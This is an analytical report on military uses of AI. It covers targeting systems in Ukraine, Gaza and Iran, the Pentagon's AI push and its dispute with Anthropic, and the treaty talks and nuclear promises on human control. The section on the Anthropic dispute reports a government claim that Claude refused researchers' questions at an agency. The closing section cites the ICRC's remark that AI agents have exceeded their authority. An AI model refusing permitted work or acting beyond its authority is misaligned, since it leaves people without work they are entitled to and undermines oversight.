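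To learn whether AI advice changes human decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign teams of serving officers and officials to face the same crisis with no adviser, with an AI adviser, or with the same advice presented as a human analyst's. They could make the advice cautious for some teams and aggressive for others, include a few deliberate mistakes, and vary the time available. Comparing the human and AI advisers would reveal automation bias, while comparing the cautious and aggressive advice would show how much the content matters. The researchers should score teams on survival and the damage from war as well as territory, and let them negotiate.

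Such a study would have to be large. If 10 per cent of teams without AI used a nuclear weapon, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 20 per cent with AI advice. With four people to a team, that is 800 people per group, compared with 214 experts in all of Lamparth's study. About 30 teams per group would be enough to detect a rise to 40 per cent. A first study of that size could show whether AI advice has a large effect, but could easily miss a smaller one that would still matter in a nuclear crisis.

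## How armed forces use AI now

Armed forces mostly use AI for narrow tasks, such as sorting intelligence, picking out targets, planning strikes and guiding drones over the last stretch of their flight. These uses give some evidence of which description of AI fits best, because they show who has the technology, how fast others copy it and how much people still decide.

### From a sensor to a strike

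An air force that wants to destroy rocket launchers can use AI to help find them, choose which to attack first and send a weapon.

| Step | What AI can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals | Decide where to look |
| Detection | Mark objects that look like launchers | Check doubtful cases |
| Ranking | Put targets in order and match them with available weapons | Set priorities and limits on civilian harm |
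| Approval | Draft the case for a strike | Accept or reject it |
| Strike | Guide the weapon, even if jamming cuts its radio link | Call off the attack, if the link still works |

The Maven Smart System is the best-known American system for the early steps. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, describes it as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

When software finds targets faster, human approval becomes the slowest step. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, one officer working 12 hours without a break has 43 seconds for each. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, argues that an officer in this position is only rubber-stamping. But if a proper check takes half an hour, about 42 officers on 12-hour shifts could do the work. AI therefore doesn't make very short approvals inevitable, and commanders accept them when they attack more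 targets than their staff can check.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computer modules that let them recognise targets in the final phase of flight. This terminal autonomy lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut it off from its pilot.

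Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the software picks the target. A pilot may mark a tank for the drone to follow, or the drone may fly to an area and find a tank for itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, states that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine, while Kempkey and colleagues report that neither side has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Both could be right. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means, even in discussions of Pentagon policy.

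Russia's Lancet drone fits Michael Horowitz's prediction that military AI would spread quickly where it grew out of commercial technology. Russia was able to use an American company's chips in its drones without being a leader in AI.

The most serious allegations about AI targeting concern Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If both figures are right, the list included up to about 3,700 people who were not militants.

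The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot inspect the system or the approval records. The officers described Lavender as ordinary machine learning that compared people's data with that of known militants. If their account is right, a system far short of AGI contributed to a great many deaths.

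In its war with Iran in 2026, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets. AI tools combined intelligence, helped rank targets and put together strike packages, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), an article from CNAS, a Washington research institute. Readers cannot tell from the total how many of these targets AI proposed first, or how carefully officers checked them. CNAS expects armed forces to adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to cyberattacks.

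Critics have linked AI to an American strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 170 people, almost all of them children and educators. Getto writes only that the strike "may be" an example of an AI targeting error, and gives no evidence about how the Americans chose the target.

Paul Scharre thinks the war exposed the limits of American superiority. In a June essay, Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the military gap by letting smaller states and armed groups do more damage than their size would suggest. The war partly supports him. AI helped the United States plan strikes on a very large scale, but Iran could still bomb Amazon's data centres in two Gulf states.

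### What the Chinese army wants

China last fought a major war in 1979, so evidence about its military AI comes mostly from documents and exercises. The army calls its goal "intelligentization", the stage that is supposed to follow mechanisation and computer networks. Chinese military writers expect the side that observes, decides and acts faster to have an advantage. They want AI to combine information from ships, aircraft, satellites and cyber units so that commanders can respond sooner.

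*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to these goals. This emphasizes using AI throughout the force more than inventing the best model, much as China's civilian strategy does. The documents are better evidence of what the army wants than of what its systems can do.

Trying to make decisions faster could create a security dilemma. If each army speeds up because it expects the other to, neither gains much, and both governments have less time to stop a clash.

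### The Pentagon's race

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued three memos on AI, data and innovation for the Pentagon, which the administration now also calls the Department of War. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the main memo, which orders the department to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance" through seven "Pace-Setting Projects" covering fighting, intelligence and administration. Hegseth wrote in it that "this transformation is a race".

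He also told the CDAO to set metrics for how fast it deploys AI and to report on them at least monthly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "Speed wins; speed dominates." In June President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

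Hegseth wants the United States to build on its lead in "integrating this technology", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War's 2026 strategy counts two decades of combat data among America's advantages, alongside computing power and good models. This race to use AI differs from the one Leopold Aschenbrenner describes. The emphasis on use resembles Jeffrey Ding's, though Hegseth wants results within months rather than decades.

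In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the projects had identified risks in using them in operations. Four projects had requirements that did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its 10 posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

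The survey shows that the Pentagon is hurrying deployment while leaving its safety staff short-handed, which is roughly what Scharre feared when he wrote about AI competition in 2021. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had at least begun to follow the principles, so the survey is not evidence that the Pentagon is sending unsafe weapons to war.

Hegseth has also set up Project Agincourt to buy robotic weapons faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Its leaders promise to judge systems by their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Of these, only competitions and exercises could expose an unreliable weapon before it hurts anyone. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare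 Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon relies on private companies for its most advanced AI, and in early 2026 it had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over who sets the limits on its use. Anthropic had said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 it and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho.

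The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it did not think current models were reliable enough, and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. The weapons exception mattered in practice because American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Emails released in court suggest that the two sides were arguing about these guardrails, not access to the models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*.

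On 27 February 2026, after the talks had failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The armed forces still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

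Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck one down on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found it to be unlawful retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the law behind that designation required only a reasonable concern about risk, not a hostile motive.

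The government told the appeals court that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

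Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, then urged the court to reconsider. They objected that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the required review. They too used the race argument, warning that the ban could deprive the government of advanced AI during its competition with China.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon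 did not use Claude for "war activities", Freedom Bunker reports. In September he had said that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

OpenAI, another supplier, says its contracts set similar limits, ruling out the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon cannot object to every limit of this kind. It may care more about the exact wording, who decides whether an operation breaks the rules, or Anthropic's public criticism.

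Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they were worried about control, but Anthropic meant unreliable software deciding whom to kill, while the Pentagon meant a company deciding what the armed forces could do. The Pentagon's fear is similar to Putin's about foreign suppliers. More reliable models would reduce Anthropic's worry about weapons but would not solve the Pentagon's problem.

### Would AI bring sudden dominance in battle?

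In January 2026 RAND published a study of how AI could change four basic contests in war. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and his colleagues compared:

1. quantity and quality
2. hiding and finding
3. centralised and decentralised command
4. cyber offence and cyber defence.

They advise American forces to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

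The argument for using large numbers of cheap weapons draws on a mathematical model from the First World War. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* illustrates it with 950 cheap drones that defeat a smaller number of better ones. In the usual form of the model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force fires more shots and spreads out the enemy's fire. If there were 100 expensive drones, each would have to be about 90 times as effective as a cheap one to match the 950. The square applies only if every drone can attack every opponent. If the drones had to fight one at a time, the expensive ones would need to be only 9.5 times as effective. ScienceBlog's claim that the cheap swarm wins "every time" is therefore too strong, and Kempkey and colleagues note that the RAND study expects sophisticated weapons to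 keep a role.

RAND's advice fits badly with the idea that one breakthrough would make a country dominant overnight. A country can copy software in minutes, but it needs factories to produce large numbers of drones, and China has a great many. Deception makes it harder for an enemy's AI to find every target, and cyber resilience limits what a surprise attack can achieve.

But the study is a preliminary assessment meant to start a more systematic debate. Anyone who expects superintelligence to invent new kinds of weapons, or to run factories that build robots by the million, could accept the study's conclusions about the near future and still fear a sudden shift later.

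### How smaller wars could lead to a catastrophe

Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe without making any country dominant. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke examined two ways this could happen, including mass killing by swarms of autonomous weapons. They thought such killing was unlikely to reach a global scale soon because the swarms would be hard to produce in sufficient numbers and would cost more than existing weapons of mass destruction.

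By a rough calculation, a country would need about 800 million drones to kill a tenth of humanity, even if every drone killed one person. Building that many would take 200 years at 4 million a year. Automated factories could shorten that time, but nuclear weapons can already kill hundreds of millions of people. Maas and his co-authors considered the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous than drones.

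Battlefield AI could add to the nuclear danger by helping to turn a smaller war into one between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues present a simple model of how this might happen directly:

great-power wars = smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those with strong pressure to escalate × share in which de-escalation fails

The formula is given without numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 50 smaller wars in a decade. Great powers back opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, strong pressure to escalate builds up in 20 per cent of those, and de-escalation works 95 per cent of the time. The expected number of great-power wars is then 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per decade. When de-escalation usually works, even a small decline in its success rate has a large effect. If AI reduced that rate from 95 to 90 per cent, the expected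 number of great-power wars would double, whereas raising great-power involvement from 20 to 25 per cent would increase it by only a quarter.

A second formula, for indirect effects, multiplies the rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war and by a factor for the instability that smaller wars cause. A factor of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect.

Kempkey and colleagues describe three pathways:

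1. A proxy or ally draws in a great power. If Chinese vessels attacked Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, for example, the United States might have to honour its defence treaty with the Philippines. Autonomous weapons could make this more likely by hitting a great power's forces by mistake.
2. Smaller wars damage relations between great powers. Military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia. AI also makes convincing false videos cheap, so governments may find it harder to agree on what happened in a crisis.
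3. Countries test AI weapons in smaller wars, and rivals hurry to match them. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange lessons from Ukraine, and China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

Kempkey and colleagues have serious doubts about their own argument, because the Cold War included dozens of proxy wars and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was real but that leaders contained it, sometimes only just. Those leaders had hours to decide, lines of communication built up over decades and a shared understanding of what might provoke a nuclear response. AI could shorten the time to decide by speeding up the fighting, and it could weaken communication and shared understanding by spreading false information. As evidence of the danger, Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 moderately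 serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. This figure shows that the warning systems were unreliable, but it doesn't show that proxy wars nearly spread.

The Cold War record is also less reassuring than it looks. If there were 40 proxy wars, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of them did. The record makes a risk much above 7 per cent per war implausible, but it can't rule out a risk of a few per cent.

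Proxies can also keep great powers from fighting each other directly. Russia used them in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the danger of a clash with NATO rose when it stopped relying on them and invaded openly in 2022. New weapons may also favour defenders. Massed armoured attacks in Ukraine have led to extremely heavy losses because of cheap drones and constant surveillance, and this could discourage other governments from starting a war.

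Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely, and think any increase may be modest. They also warn against adding their pathways together, because the spread of AI contributes to more than one of them.

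## Talks on autonomous weapons and human control

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Governments have made separate promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but none of these are in a treaty.

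The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. This makes weak compromises likely, but it is probably also one reason the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are willing to discuss the subject there.

### What new rules would add

An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, and a drone flown by a remote pilot is not autonomous. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people who activate an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires these people to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

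Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any tank it finds. She first checks that no civilians are nearby. In the fourth hour, refugees shelter beside an abandoned tank, and the drone attacks it. The law requires her to take precautions but does not specify how large an area the drone may search, for how long, or whether she must be able to call it back.

Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to target people directly. The officer's drone attacks vehicles, so it would probably be regulated rather than banned. The rules might limit its patrol to an hour or require a radio link.

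### The elements agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the member states asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). That wording left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

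He described the report to diplomats a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons after years of failing to do so. They confirmed that humanitarian law applies, required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with it, and listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. France's delegate said the report also confirmed the two-tier approach.

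Delegations had to bargain to reach agreement on control. In March the American delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. By September it was praising the paragraphs on "control and human judgment". According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise this control directly or indirectly, which gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it.

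The experts also dropped several provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists among them references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

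Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Without such a rule, the officer's drone might be able to add trucks to its list of targets after launch.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, which he said could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. Russia also objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them.

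The American delegate was open to new work but wanted more time for it. The experts still had to settle, for example, how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, which would also serve as a confidence-building measure.

The ICRC replied that the experts had mostly restated general principles when developers and soldiers needed specific guidance. Its delegate stressed that the experts' old mandate was over and thought the remaining disagreements belonged in treaty negotiations. Austria warned that, without common rules, each government would interpret the law differently.

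The United States thinks the unanswered questions show that negotiations would be premature, while Norway and the ICRC think governments will answer them only by negotiating. The questions remain open after ten years of discussion, which gives some support to the second view. But Singapore's delegate raised the serious difficulty that a treaty would do little if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out of it.

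### The Review Conference

The member states hold a Review Conference every five years, and the one in November 2026 had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members (about 55 per cent). In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the head of the ICRC had asked for a ban by 2026.

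Campaigners and the ICRC now wanted negotiations to finish within a year. In early October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reported.

The conference stalled on its first morning, 16 November. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Diplomats spent much of the week behind closed doors.

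That detail comes from Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which reprints a report by the news agency AFP. AFP had also seen a draft under which states would negotiate a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have codified existing humanitarian law for autonomous weapons, with further rules where appropriate. A diplomat said only one delegation still actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) identifies Russia as the main obstacle.

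Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries stood behind Russia. Some evidence supports this. The United States opposed binding rules, and The Insider, a Russian-language news site citing The Guardian, reported that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey wanted a document that was only politically binding. These countries could disagree with Russia about the process and still not want the treaty that most members sought.

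The conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November. It gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The choice of verb lets governments work on a text without committing to negotiate a treaty. It may matter less than the consensus rule, since any member could have blocked a treaty at the end of formal negotiations anyway. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which required only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity,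 and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

If one country blocks the result in 2028, the others could negotiate a treaty in another forum. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025, five of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the mine ban. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks could deepen divisions.

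### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they show where governments stand. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted three resolutions on military uses of AI and autonomy, described in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

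In a new resolution, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. In the third, which passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, the Assembly asked the Geneva experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations" on autonomous weapons.

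The UN's summary names every opponent, but it does not name the states that abstained on nuclear command. The nuclear powers voted as follows:

| State | AI in nuclear command | Military AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| Britain, France | Against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| China | Not against | In favour or absent | Abstained |
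| India, Pakistan | Not against | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |

The United States, Britain and France voted against the General Assembly resolution on human control over nuclear command, although they had promised such control themselves in 2022. They probably did so because the resolution asked for more than they had promised. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies and doctrines showing how they would put human control into practice, which could reveal how their systems work. Their votes are therefore not good evidence that these governments want machines to launch missiles.

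US opposition to the other two resolutions was newer. When an Assembly committee first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023, the United States neither opposed the text nor abstained (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). It also did neither when the committee voted on military AI a year later (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). But the Biden administration had strongly resisted any mandate to negotiate a treaty.

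The Trump administration objects more generally to the UN's role in AI governance. In February 2026, an American diplomat opposed a UN scientific panel on AI, saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). Russia made a procedural argument in 2023, when its delegate said that a resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine the experts' work in Geneva. India also voted against that resolution, but it neither opposed the 2025 version nor abstained.

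China says it would favour a binding treaty "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by Excélsior. This wording lets China support the idea of a treaty without saying when it would accept one.

On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus opposed the resolution, and China abstained again. The resolution asked for more than the Assembly had in 2024 and 2025 but received about as much support. Three weeks later in Geneva, however, the small minority could refuse the request because decisions there required consensus.

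### Summits and voluntary guidelines

Governments have also tried to agree on responsible uses of military AI without writing a treaty. They held summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in Spain in 2026. In 2023, the United States launched voluntary guidelines, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a research and campaign group in Washington, thinks the summits have done useful work but lack American, Russian and Chinese support. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he adds that the first draft of the Political Declaration called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not. He says diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under President Trump, whose administration wants to adopt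 military AI faster.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than to accept limits on other weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements.

| Date | Who made the promise | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons, through political leaders |
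| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same, for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2024 | States endorsing the Seoul summit document, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan | The same as in August 2022 |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
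| 2024 | US Congress | The execution of presidential decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2025 | China | All "relevant weapons systems" |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | United States | Informing and executing presidential decisions, "in all cases" |
| May 2026 | Russia | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" |

Pakistan has also urged all nuclear states to endorse the principle. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise.

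The 2022 statement by the three Western powers could restrict AI in early warning and planning because it includes the word "informing", whereas the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final choice. If AI reads the radar data and writes the options, and a president then chooses one, a person has made the decision but has not controlled everything that informed it.

The statement Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima on 16 November 2024 was the first between the two countries to link nuclear weapons and AI. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting echoed the White House's account, so both sides confirmed the statement in writing. It was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

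### What Trump and Xi agreed

The latest promise has a much weaker basis. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, two months after their governments announced a dialogue on AI. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using "SI" for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

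VOA reported that neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks. Trump, Xi and Putin did publish a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026)). Since the leaders could agree on a written statement about nuclear war, the lack of one on AI is a reason for caution.

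Bessent's account is also ambiguous. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would rule out a drone that picks its own target. If the agreement covers only "major" actions, such a drone might be acceptable, but nobody has said what counts as major. He did not mention nuclear use, although a nuclear attack would surely qualify. American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week, which is hard to reconcile with his broader wording and fits the narrower wording better.

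Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions people must make. Otherwise, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI. He also thinks analysts have too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, which makes those decisions harder to define.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself, but an operator can stop it. Kimball says keeping a human in the loop is necessary for nuclear weapons but clearly insufficient, because it would not prevent every kind of accident that AI could cause.

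Kimball's objection is mainly about what happens before the decision. A president with a few minutes to respond may see only a list of targets chosen by an algorithm, and may trust that list too much. Like Herbert Lin, Kimball also worries about attacks on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A president's authority to say no would not stop the other side from misreading such an attack.

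Some of these promises would rule out very little. The Soviet Perimetr system, for example, would be compatible with the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on, because it left the final decision to officers in a bunker. It fits less easily with Russia's own statement of May 2026, in which Russia promised strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, because Perimetr was built to work even after those leaders had died.

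Kimball proposes more specific limits, which he calls "firebreaks". Governments would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems, and would not let AI choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. They would also report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear command to an international group of experts. He wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation too, so that leaders have more time to question a warning.

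These limits would be hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to some of a country's most secret software to know whether AI had drafted a target list. Some limits might also sacrifice benefits, because AI could improve early warning. Disconnecting warning systems from launch systems would keep that benefit, so it seems easier to start there than with a ban on AI in planning. The major nuclear powers are not currently discussing how to implement any of these limits.

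### Has existential language helped?

Diplomats in Geneva mostly argue about civilians, proportionality and accountability. Every government there accepts humanitarian law, so this language gives them some common ground, and Russia and the United States were able to agree to the September report. But it also helps opponents of a treaty, who can answer that the law already exists, and it leaves less room to discuss dangers to peace itself, such as an arms race or an accidental war. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) welcomed discussions in the General Assembly partly because they could cover those dangers as well as ethics.

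CNA reports that Pope Leo XIV and many campaign groups have treated the issue as existential. Before the November conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of "existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems" in the group's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners often use "existential" more loosely than philosophers do. Their immediate concern is that these weapons will kill civilians unlawfully and become too common to regulate. That would be terrible, but it would not by itself be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

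There is little sign that this language has changed any government's position. Support in the General Assembly has stayed at around 165 votes since 2024, and the main opponents have not changed their positions. The number of states calling for negotiations rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, but Varella attributes this to more countries joining, including a group of African states, and does not mention existential arguments. The experts then removed even the reference to ethics from their report. The language may still affect public attention, which could influence governments later.

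Fears about loss of control may be more useful to treaty supporters when they are tied to specific evidence. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters before the conference that regulation had become urgent because AI agents had shown they could exceed their authority. His argument is about whether people can predict what a weapon will do. It supports the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and people can accept it without believing that autonomous weapons threaten human survival.

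## Proposals to limit advanced AI itself

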